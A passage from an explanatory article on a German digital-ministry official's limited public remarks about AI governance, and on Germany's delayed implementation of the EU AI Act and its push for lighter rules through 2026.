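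The session's format partly explains why Schnorr did not discuss AI. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *CORRECTION IGF 2024-Day 1-Plenary-Main Session 4 Looking back, moving forward* (2024), the moderator puts the question about fast-changing technologies to the speakers from Norway, the United States and Uzbekistan. Schnorr could still have addressed AI, since the compact provided for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and Japan's vice-minister Takuo Imagawa suggested holding that dialogue at the forum. Schnorr repeated his general warning against overlapping bodies but did not apply it to AI.

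His last known remarks on the subject date from 11 April 2025, less than a month before the BMDV lost its digital tasks. At a technology summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency ANI that Germany and India were working "very closely together" on digitisation and AI on the basis of shared democratic values. He called that day's expert talks very fruitful. The Tribune's report *Working together with India in digitisation and AI* includes no details from him about projects or rules.

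In these remarks, Schnorr spoke most often and most clearly about how decisions about the internet should be made, and much less about what the rules for AI should contain. He took no position on foundation models, self-regulation or the Act's risk groups, and he did not address severe or long-term AI risk. The remarks are too few and too brief to show that he considered such risks unimportant.

### The German position since 2025

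The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave member states a year to set up their supervision, according to the questions reproduced in the Bundesregierung's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024). Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains that Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 because its coalition had collapsed. A ministerial draft of the implementing law followed that September. The BMDS, the new ministry by then responsible for AI, pressed for a softer Act. In a speech to the Bundestag published by the Bundesregierung, it called for "smart regulation" that would allow innovation, while acknowledging that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for Europe. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from that August. Germany had thus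 moved from seeking lighter rules for foundation models to seeking them for applications, which is where Germany, France and Italy had wanted the law to regulate in 2023.
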